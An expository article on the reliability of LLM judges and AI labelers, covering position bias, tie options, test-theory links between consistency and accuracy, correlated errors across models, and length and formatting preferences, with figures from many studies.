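Telling an AI judge to ignore position does little to keep its verdict the same when the answers are swapped. When Zheng and colleagues cut this instruction from their prompt, along with the request for an explanation, GPT-4's order consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5%, or two pairs out of 80. GPT-3.5 was consistent on six fewer pairs and Claude-v1 on one fewer.

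Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency from 23.8% to 56.2%, which showed that much of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A". With the new names, its remaining bias was mostly toward the second answer. The number of pairs GPT-4 judged consistently changed by only one.

Adding an option that a judge almost never uses can still change its other choices. Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" to the possible verdicts, and with the article placed first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it for only one of 1,200 pairs. Yet its flip rate in that layout rose from 53% to 70%, because it picked the first summary even more often.

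More detailed instructions had small and uneven effects on agreement with people. When Lee and colleagues replaced a basic question with full rating guidelines, PaLM 2's agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries but fell from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness.

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), small changes to the prompt altered both which items models preferred and how consistent their choices were. The models compared every possible pair of items, such as names, in both orders. The study measured inconsistency by the smallest number of choices that would have to be removed to leave a ranking in which every remaining choice favored the higher-ranked item.

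### Choosing, scoring and pricing

A developer can ask a labeler to compare two answers by choosing one, scoring both, or saying how much money each is worth. In principle these methods should agree, since a labeler who prefers one answer should also score it higher and pay more for it.

When Zheng and colleagues asked models to score both answers instead of picking a winner, GPT-4's order consistency fell from 65.0% to 51.2%. GPT-3.5's rose from 46.2% to 55.0%, and Claude-v1's fell slightly. GPT-4's drop is probably real given the 80 pairs tested, but no format was best for all three models.

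Scoring one answer at a time avoids the problem of answer order, but the order of the possible scores listed in the prompt could also affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position. It also rotates the criteria when a prompt asks about several at once.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test using prices in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a traveler's or renter's preferences. They then asked for the most this person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel, and how much the price of one of two such offers would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

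Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and up to $450 for flight B, which costs $380. Flight A is then worth $100 more than its price to that person, and flight B $70 more. If the model compares the two offers directly, it should estimate that B would have to be $30 cheaper to be as good a deal as A.

The models' answers often differed between the two methods, even though Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the results, which removes most of the random variation. Depending on the model, the difference was larger than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons. In one to six of the 48, the model favored opposite offers under the two methods. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, with six, while GPT-5.5 had one.

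Changing the type of question made the models' answers less consistent than comparing two offers indirectly did. The researchers also compared the answer to a direct question about offers A and B with the sum of the answers to two questions that linked A and B through a third offer. For each model, the direct and indirect results favored opposite offers in at most four of 96 comparisons.

The size of the mismatch varied by subject. When Ford and colleagues assigned each item the single value that best fit all of a model's answers, the typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. They caution that hotels aren't necessarily harder, because the questions were structured differently in each subject.

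The models in this experiment estimated another person's preferences about travel and housing rather than comparing chatbot answers. Ford and colleagues also had no human participants. The experiment therefore shows that these models contradict themselves across formats, but not that they do so more than people, whose stated prices also change with the framing of a question.

### What the usual repairs do

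Adding worked examples to the prompt can make an AI labeler more consistent when answers are reordered. When Zheng and colleagues included three sample judgments, GPT-4's order consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. GPT-3.5 also became more consistent, but its bias moved from the first position to the second. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, adding eight examples to the detailed prompt for summaries cut PaLM 2's agreement with people from 77.4% to 69.8%, although two examples improved its harmlessness labels.

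Another approach is to let the judge declare a tie, but on its own this often makes verdicts less consistent. With the article first, GPT-5-mini gave conflicting verdicts across the two orders on 27% of summary pairs when Zarei and colleagues required a winner, and on 39% when they allowed ties. With ties allowed, it reversed its choice less often, but on 26% of pairs it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

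When Zarei and colleagues combined the tie option with a step in which the judge first analyzed each summary in writing, criterion by criterion, GPT-5-mini's rate of conflicting verdicts fell to 18%. But most of its consistent verdicts were now ties. It picked the same winner in both orders in only 15% of comparisons, down from 73% under the simple forced choice. This is an improvement if the summaries really were equally good, but otherwise the judge became more consistent by withholding judgment. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations without human labels.

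Developers can also create ties by asking about each pair in both orders and treating any flip as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. The remaining labels are fairly coherent. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries for which a judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, in which the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. However, this method can discard many pairs. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, only 117 of 800 sets had the same winner in both orders for all three pairs.

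Another method, which takes less compute, is to ask once per pair with the answers in random order. Over many pairs, a bias toward the first position then helps and hurts each chatbot about equally, so their overall win rates are roughly fair. But the bias still affects the individual labels, which are what a reward model is trained on.

Averaging the judge's results over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, also corrects the individual labels. In the simple model above, X leads by d + b in one order and d − b in the other. The average is d, so the label no longer depends on which answer came first.

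But d is only the judge's own assessment of the two answers. If the judge overrates X because X is padded, it does so in both orders, and averaging doesn't correct the mistake. Averaging also can't reveal a difference the judge doesn't detect. A judge that always picks the first answer averages exactly 50–50 on every pair, a result that doesn't depend on order but contains no information about quality.

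In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, LLM judges compared edits made by people with edits made by AI. The judges preferred the human edits 55.6% of the time when those edits came first and 20.2% when they came second, even though repeated runs in the same order gave very similar results. The benchmark reports the average, 37.9%.

Suppose every flip favored the first video. The judges then preferred the human edit in both orders in 20.2% of comparisons, preferred the AI edit in both orders in 44.4%, and chose whichever video came first in the other 35.4%. Even if every consistent judgment was correct, the human edit could be better in anywhere from 20.2% to 55.6% of comparisons. Averaging the two orders gives the midpoint of that range because it counts each flip as half a win for each edit, regardless of which was better.

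## Whether a more consistent labeler is a better judge

Lowering the temperature, taking a majority vote and averaging over both response orders all make an LLM judge more consistent. We can use a formula from test theory, the branch of psychology that studies how well tests and raters measure things, to calculate how much that consistency can improve the judge's accuracy.

### The formula that links consistency to accuracy

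Think of each score a labeler gives as the sum of two parts. One is the labeler's stable opinion, which is the average score it would give if it judged the same answer many times. The other is random error, which has nothing to do with how good the answer is. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable opinion. It equals the correlation between two rounds of scores for the same answers, where 0 means the two rounds are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Then:

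correlation of scores with the truth = correlation of stable opinion with the truth × √reliability

On average, random error doesn't change how much scores rise or fall with the truth, but it adds unrelated variation, which lowers the correlation. At a reliability of 0.60, the standard deviation of a labeler's stable opinion is √0.60, or about 0.77, times that of the scores, so the correlation with the truth is about 77% of what it would be without the error.

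Reliability therefore limits accuracy. A labeler with a reliability of 0.25 can't correlate with the truth at more than 0.50, however good its stable opinion is. Even perfect reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a labeler with a reliability of 1 can still have any value for the first factor in the formula.

Suppose a human annotator has a reliability of 0.60 and a stable opinion that correlates 0.90 with the truth. Suppose also that a machine has a reliability of 0.95, but its stable opinion correlates only 0.65 with the truth.

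| Labeler | Reliability | One label and the truth | Average of three | Average of unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Machine | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The third and fourth columns use a companion formula for the reliability of an average of k labels:

reliability of the average = k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability)

Three human labels have a combined reliability of 0.82, and three machine runs have 0.98. Averaging helps the human labels far more because they had more noise to remove. The table also assumes that the three people share one stable opinion. If they have different blind spots, averaging cancels some of those too, and the result is better than 0.81. Averaging three runs of one machine doesn't cancel its blind spots, because every run has the same ones.

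If human reliability fell below about 0.50, one human label would be less accurate than one machine label, and real annotators may well be in that range. In the three-day retest of people choosing between chatbot answers, participants favored the same answer 68% of the time, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.36 if both answers are equally likely to be chosen. If their stable opinions track the truth as closely as assumed before, one such label would correlate 0.54 with the truth, making it less accurate than the machine label. The average of three would correlate 0.71 and be more accurate than the machine label.

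A minimum standard for consistency can therefore reject the better labeler. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes that a judge should pass consistency checks, including a reliability above 0.7, before anyone compares it with people. In the example, the machine would pass that threshold and the human would fail. A threshold makes sense for ruling out labelers whose verdicts are almost pure noise, but not for choosing between two moderately reliable ones.

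### The same judge can have many reliabilities

The formula also needs a reliability figure for the right set of answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much that figure can depend on the answers instead of the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Zhu chose which of the claims each answer contained, so the right verdict on every claim was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer contained the claims on its checklist, and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers.

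Zhu calculated KR-20, a common reliability statistic that measures how similarly the ten items on a checklist rank the answers. Haiku's verdicts scored 0.522, and the answer key, which contains no errors, scored 0.523. Both scores were low because the answers didn't differ much in overall quality. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers varied.

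Mistakes can even raise KR-20, because an error that recurs within an answer counts as a real difference between answers. Haiku's errors clustered in certain questions and answers. If it had made errors at the same rates but at random, KR-20 would have been about 0.47.

KR-20 measures consistency across checklist items, not across repeated runs, but both kinds of consistency depend on how much the answers vary in quality. A labeler will look more reliable on a mix of excellent and terrible answers than on pairs of similar quality. Comparing a human's reliability on one data set with a model's on another can therefore rank the less reliable labeler higher.

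### When removing noise did improve judgment

The best case for consistency comes from research on human experts. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analyzed how 29 clinical psychologists used personality test results to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the test scores that best predicted that psychologist's judgments. Although the fitting didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses, these formulas predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28.

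A psychologist who weighs the same scores differently from one day to the next adds random error. The formula avoids this error by applying the psychologist's usual weights every time. If removing random error were the only change, the gain would imply that the psychologists' judgments had a reliability of about 0.82.

Later studies found the same pattern. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects several. In one, students predicted the grades of graduate students. The students' predictions correlated 0.33 with the grades, while formulas fitted to those predictions correlated 0.50. *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008), a meta-analysis of 249 task settings, found that replacing judges with formulas fitted to their judgments improved accuracy on average.

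Dawes also found that formulas with random weights did about as well as the fitted ones, 0.51 in the grades study, as long as each weight had the right sign, so that better test scores counted in a student's favor. This weakens the explanation, since the fitted formulas may have succeeded less because they preserved each judge's insight than because they applied any sensible rule consistently. That is encouraging for LLM judges in one way, because a judge that applied roughly the right criteria every time could beat a thoughtful but erratic annotator.

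Goldberg's formulas kept all or most of each psychologist's stable opinion and removed the noise, so they raised reliability and left the other factor in the equation nearly unchanged. But an LLM judge isn't fitted to the annotator it replaces, so using one changes both factors, and its stable opinion could be better or worse than the annotator's. The formulas also used test scores whose meaning psychologists already understood, whereas a language model has to identify which features of an answer matter.

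A reward model trained on human labels is a closer parallel, since developers do fit it to people's choices. In *Rating Roulette*, setting an LLM judge's temperature to 0 didn't improve accuracy, even though this also seems like a parallel because it removes noise while keeping the same judge. Perhaps this is because a single run follows one line of reasoning instead of averaging over many.

### Consistent judges and human ratings

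Tiwari tested directly whether judges that score consistently also agree with people. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote three answers to each of 100 questions on facts, instructions, math, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two small open models scored each answer three times using a shared set of criteria.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
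| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama 3 was the more consistent of the two but the less accurate on every measure. Its repeated scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of only 0.28 points, so its reliability is close to 1. By the formula, averaging repeated scores would therefore barely raise its correlation of 0.275.

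The models' agreement with people varied by subject. On factual questions, the two models' scores correlated 0.59 and 0.68 with people's. On math, Llama 3's correlation was 0.03, so its scores were almost unrelated to people's even though Llama 3 scored consistently. Answer length explains little of this, since controlling for it changed the overall correlations by less than 0.03.

The nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, far higher than in most of the studies of human labels, and Tiwari doesn't explain why. Perhaps GPT-2's answers were easy to score because they were either plainly right or plainly nonsense, but that would make the models' poor performance more surprising. Tiwari also doesn't give the model judges' temperature setting, which may partly explain their high self-agreement.

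Both judges date from 2024 and are small, so the experiment shows that a judge can be consistent without being accurate, but not that this is usual. Sunkavalli found a milder version of the problem in larger and newer models. Most of the twelve judges scored the Brazilian essays reliably, but the average of three scores had a correlation of only 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. For the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, the formula implies that averaging unlimited repeats would raise the correlation from 0.56 to no more than about 0.58.

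Noise in the human scores also lowers these correlations. To account for this, Sunkavalli used a second collection of 1,400 English essays that two trained raters had each scored independently, with the typical gap between the raters as the benchmark. The best judge's error was smaller than this gap on one of the four essay sets (2.63 points against 2.74). It was larger on the other three, and nearly twice as large on one of them (3.54 against 1.88).

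Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored Brazilian essays to estimate and correct for each judge's harshness, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160 on the 1,000-point scale. Repeating the judgments more times could have removed a few points at most. For preference pairs, though, correcting for harshness wouldn't change the winner.

### Averaging more reasoning made PaLM 2 worse

In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, averaging seemed to lower agreement with human labels, although it should at least do no harm. With one set of written reasons for each order of the summaries at temperature 0, PaLM 2's labels matched people's on 78.0% of the Reddit summary pairs. They then sampled 16 sets of reasons at higher temperatures and averaged the resulting label probabilities. Agreement fell to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3, 75.1% at 0.5, 74.0% at 0.7 and 72.8% at 1.0.

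A five-point drop measured on at least 3,000 pairs isn't due to chance. Lee and colleagues suspect that higher temperatures produce worse reasoning, but they read through examples and found no common pattern in the errors.

Another of their results supports the idea that the sampled reasoning shared a fault. Using 4 samples instead of 16 changed agreement by no more than 0.4 points. If the samples had made independent mistakes, averaging 16 samples should have canceled many more of those mistakes than averaging 4.

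Lee and colleagues changed the temperature and the number of samples together, so their experiment doesn't show that averaging itself was harmful. They don't report results for a single sample at temperature 1, which might have done even worse than 72.8%. *Rating Roulette* compared voting with single samples at the same temperature, using newer models, and found that voting helped slightly. The two results are compatible if voting recovers some of the performance lost to sampling. The size of that loss seems to depend on the model, since it was large for PaLM 2 and negligible for the models in *Rating Roulette*.

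The way Lee and colleagues combined the samples could also have contributed. If a few bad sets of reasons led PaLM 2 to assign 95% to the wrong summary, they could outweigh a larger number of good sets that led it to assign 60% to the right one. A majority vote would have limited the influence of the bad sets, but Lee and colleagues didn't report one.

### When people reconsider after reading GPT-4's argument

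So far, accuracy has meant agreement with people, but people make mistakes, so a judge that disagrees with a person may be right. When MT-Bench raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its argument. The raters were willing to change their vote in 34% of cases, called GPT-4's judgment reasonable but kept their vote in about 41%, and rejected it in the remaining 25%.

One case shows how an argument could correct a rater's mistake. The request was for headlines about bio-energy that also addressed its ethical dilemmas. GPT-4 pointed out that one chatbot's headlines didn't mention ethics. A rater who had overlooked that part of the request could check the claim in seconds and would be right to switch.

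In other cases GPT-4 wrote an equally fluent argument for the wrong answer. In one, a customer buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. One chatbot gave the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 correctly found subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second chatbot right. The total is $280, which GPT-4 found when asked the question without the chatbots' answers. A rater in a hurry might well accept GPT-4's argument, because every step except the final addition is correct.

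Error correction alone could explain a 34% rate of changed votes. The earlier estimate from MT-Bench's agreement rates was that people missed the choice most people would make on 11% of pairs and GPT-4 missed it on 6%. If so, the person had missed it in about two thirds of their disagreements, and raters changed their votes less often than they should have. But the estimate is rough, and it doesn't show whether the raters who switched were the ones who had been wrong.

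An experiment could test whether raters were corrected or merely persuaded: show some of them GPT-4's case for the answer it had rejected. If they switched about as often, the argument's fluency would explain the switches. Without such a test, the 34% switch rate is good evidence that many human votes aren't firmly held, but weak evidence that GPT-4's verdicts were more accurate.

### Tests with known answers

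The cleanest comparisons use items whose right verdict doesn't depend on opinion. In the first of two small comparisons of this kind in 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each by repeating the list in other words. The padded version adds no information, so a judge shouldn't prefer it. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 in two.

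In the second, GPT-4 judged answers to ten math questions in both orders and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Yet math was one of the subjects where its verdicts changed least when the answers were swapped, with an order consistency of 86%. Asking GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to 6, though it still sometimes copied mistakes from the answers. Having it solve the problem separately and adding that solution to the prompt reduced them to 3. The improvement came from better information about the right answer rather than from repeated judging.

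Norman and colleagues have since measured consistency and accuracy on the same items for 17 judges. The items come from JudgeBench, which has an answer key, and the judges ran at temperature 0.

| Judge | Alpha between runs | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Correct verdicts, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 95.6% |
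| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.929 | 8.5% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 86.8% |
| GLM-5 | 0.840 | 22.7% | 80.4% |

Of the 17 judges, the three most consistent were the two most accurate and the least accurate, Qwen 3 8B. GLM-5 repeated its verdicts least often but was right far more often than Qwen. The correlation between consistency and accuracy is about 0.33, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Excluding Qwen raises it to about 0.64. Among most of these judges, consistency probably does go with accuracy, but someone who chose a judge by its consistency could have chosen the least accurate one.

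Order consistency is a much better guide to accuracy. The correlation between a judge's accuracy and its flip rate, which is how often it changes its choice when the two answers are swapped, is about −0.9. This is partly true by definition, because only one of the two answers is right, so a judge that changes its choice after a swap must have been wrong once.

The same arithmetic gives a rough breakdown of the errors. The average judge was wrong on about 19% of the items. Two runs in the same order differed on about 4% or 5% of items, which accounts for around two percentage points of error. Flips account for around nine points, including those two. If we ignore ties, the remaining 10 or 11 points, more than half of the errors, are cases in which the judge picked the same wrong answer in both orders. Neither majority votes nor averaging over both orders can correct those.

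At temperature 0, these judges would repeat nearly all of their mistakes, though random error would make up a larger share of the mistakes at higher temperatures.

People's everyday preferences are a poor substitute for answer keys on items like these. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 matched human votes on nearly the same share of MT-Bench's non-tied comparisons (84.1% and 84.8%), but Opus was right on 95.6% of JudgeBench and Llama on 66.4%.

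### What the repeated mistakes look like

Almost all of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors on Zhu's checklists involved crediting answers with claims they didn't contain. It did this for 10.4% of the absent claims and overlooked only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors. Zhu ran each checklist once, so some of these errors might disappear in a second run. The clustering suggests that many would remain, and that rewriting a few lines would help more than rerunning all of them.

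A preference for longer answers, the classic systematic error, may have become less important. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between how much longer one answer was and whether the judge chose it, and found it was less than 0.011 for all 21 judges in that part of their study. They caution that they used only one prompt and one measure. All 21 correlations are also oddly close to zero, since chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02 with this many pairs.

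Judges may also be steady because they don't respond to changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with two types of edit. The first type altered surface features such as format or length, which shouldn't affect the verdict, so a judge that missed every change would score perfectly on this test. The second made a small change to the quality being judged, which should affect the verdict. Judges that scored at least 0.90 for stability under the first type averaged 0.945 on that measure, but 0.319 for responding to the second.

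Human votes have this problem too. In the same study, a simple predictor that used only surface form reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. People may not have voted on looks, since good answers often look good, but a judge could match their votes fairly often without understanding what it read.

Yagubyan argues that the choice of judge may distort results more than the randomness within any one judge does. Adding a second model would help if the two made different mistakes, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten LLM judges provide only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

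## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Agreement between two judges is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two LLM judges each pick the better answer 80% of the time, and both pick X. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so there is a 94% chance that X is better. If they always make mistakes on the same pairs, the second judge adds no information and the chance stays at 80%. With an error correlation of 0.5, the chance is 86%.

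Different models can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Developers train them on much of the same public text, use similar methods to turn them into chatbots, and sometimes start from the same base model or train one model on another's answers. If a false claim is common on the web, models from different companies can all learn it. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the claim is true, because they didn't arrive at it independently.

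### The effective number of judges

A formula from survey statistics converts correlated raters into an equivalent number of independent ones. If there are n raters and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If judges' errors correlate at r, n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Nine judges are therefore worth 1.8 independent judges when r is 0.5, and 5 when r is 0.1. As more judges join, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no number of judges can be worth more than two independent ones when r is 0.5. If this formula applies to Hossain and colleagues' estimate that ten judges are worth about 3.5, the correlation is about 0.21.

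The formula covers only errors that vary from item to item, so it misses any harshness that all the judges share.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models, mostly from before 2025. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

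Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. People taking the same tests might also share many wrong answers, but Kim and colleagues had no human test-takers for comparison. Their stronger evidence is that models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors, as we would expect if common origins matter.

More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models when it compared each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Accurate models mostly miss hard questions, but this seems to explain little of the overlap, since mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Errors in the answer key could also contribute,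 because good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

In more recent work, different models still often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These overlaps matter because a judge that makes the same mistake as a chatbot will mark the chatbot's wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

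### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective number of raters in a panel of nine judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and a judge's label counted as an error if it differed from the human majority.

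The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 1,000 preference pairs with known right answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 or rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning first raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

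Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on three sets of language tasks. That implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same sets. But the comparison favors people because their majority vote defined the right answer, so a model that avoids a common human mistake is marked wrong. The preference pairs had an independent answer key, but no human estimate is available for them.

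### What a different model family changes

Developers often try to avoid shared errors by combining judges from different model families, meaning groups of related models from one company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two judges have error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of r, they are both wrong at this rate:

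both wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of items. With a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces this to 8.2%. Most of that reduction disappears if the judge from the other family is wrong on 25% of items instead of 20%, because both are then wrong on 9.5%.

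Gorbett and colleagues got a similar result when they tested 15 open models on true and false claims. They used simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

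In Kohli's panel, errors on the sentence pairs correlated at 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different companies. The correlation was highest between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. On the preference pairs, the gap between same-company and different-company correlations was larger, at 0.11.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues presented models with opposite claims separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models accept both claims, each must have made a mistake. But if both accept only the false claim, neither contradicts itself, just as a judge can pick the same wrong answer whichever order the answers appear in. After correcting for a tendency to say yes, the researchers found that contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written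 verdicts, depending on the test, while the rest looked like ordinary agreement.

### What judges share with each other but not with people

Most preference pairs have no answer key, so researchers can't count errors directly, but they can check whether models agree with each other more than with people. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had models translate English sentences into other languages and back. Three small LLM judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored how well the meaning survived, from 1 to 5. Three professional linguists scored 300 of the same results on that scale.

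| Raters | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 0.83 |
| Two people | 0.71 |
| One LLM judge and one person | About 0.65 |
| Average of three judges and average of three people | 0.78 |

The judges' lower random error can't fully explain this pattern. If all six raters had the same underlying opinion and differed only in how much random error they made, a judge and a person would correlate at √(0.83 × 0.71), or about 0.77, but they actually correlate at 0.65. Dividing 0.65 by 0.77 suggests that the judges' shared opinion and the people's shared opinion correlate at only about 0.85. The two groups' averages also correlate at 0.78, compared with the roughly 0.91 expected if both groups had the same opinion.

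The judges therefore seem to share something that the people don't. It could be a mistake, such as missing sarcasm, or an advantage, such as noticing a lost detail that people tend to skim over. The people also share something that the judges don't. Researchers can't tell from the correlations which group is closer to the truth; they would need an independent measure of how much meaning survived.

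Burkert and colleagues selected equal numbers of results from four ranges of judge scores, which tends to raise the correlation between judges. This may have exaggerated the pattern, but probably only slightly, because the judges also correlated at 0.80 across the full data. The raters scored single translations for one quality, which is a narrower task than choosing between two chatbot answers.

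### Similar observations, different priorities

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of chatbot answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Two judges picked the same overall winner 74% of the time. When they picked different winners, they still agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute.

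In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 whose judgments of insight were stable found the first more insightful. They disagreed mainly about which quality mattered more. Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute influenced each judge's choices. These weights differed between judges but stayed similar across separate samples from the same judge.

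The 86% figure excludes two judges with severe position bias and counts only attribute choices that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. Agreement was lower on some of the most important attributes. When judges picked different winners, they agreed 66% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64% on which was more factually accurate. These low rates are partly expected, since judges who disagree about which answer is correct will often pick different winners.

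Seven people showed a similar pattern on 23 cases, agreeing on 62% of overall choices but 92% of attribute comparisons. The cases were few and mostly chosen because models disagreed on them, so they don't show whether people differ from each other more than models do.

These results suggest that combining judges' verdicts partly means combining their priorities. Averaging a judge that gives more weight to detail with one that gives more weight to brevity produces a compromise, but it doesn't correct an attribute that both misjudge. Priorities are also easier to change than attribute judgments. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

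### Length

Judges can make the same mistakes because they share a preference for some surface feature. People have some of these preferences too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared how length affected the choices that experts and four models made between answers to scientific questions. The table shows the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of being chosen when its length relative to the other answer rises by one standard deviation. The estimates account for differences in citations and in how much unique content each answer has.

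| Labeler | SciArena, 12,249 pairs | ResearchQA, 169 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | 0.0 | Not significant |

Three of the models favored longer answers in both data sets. People favored them only in ResearchQA, where their preference was stronger than any model's. But every ResearchQA pair compared answers from the same two chatbots. If people liked one chatbot for other reasons and it usually wrote more, their preference for it could look like a preference for length.

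Skywork Critic, the only one of the four trained specifically to judge, showed no clear preference for longer responses. Telling the models to ignore length changed at most 3% of their choices on SciArena. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and choice in 21 judges, so the preference isn't universal among models either.

### Formatting and style

To isolate other preferences, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one feature at a time. It then compared the choices of reward models and LLM judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature.

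On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the version with more structure, such as bulleted lists, 89.5% of the time, and people favored it about as often. In a sample of the labels used to train the reward models, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Those labels cover different pairs, so the gap between the two figures doesn't establish that the models exaggerated a mild human preference.

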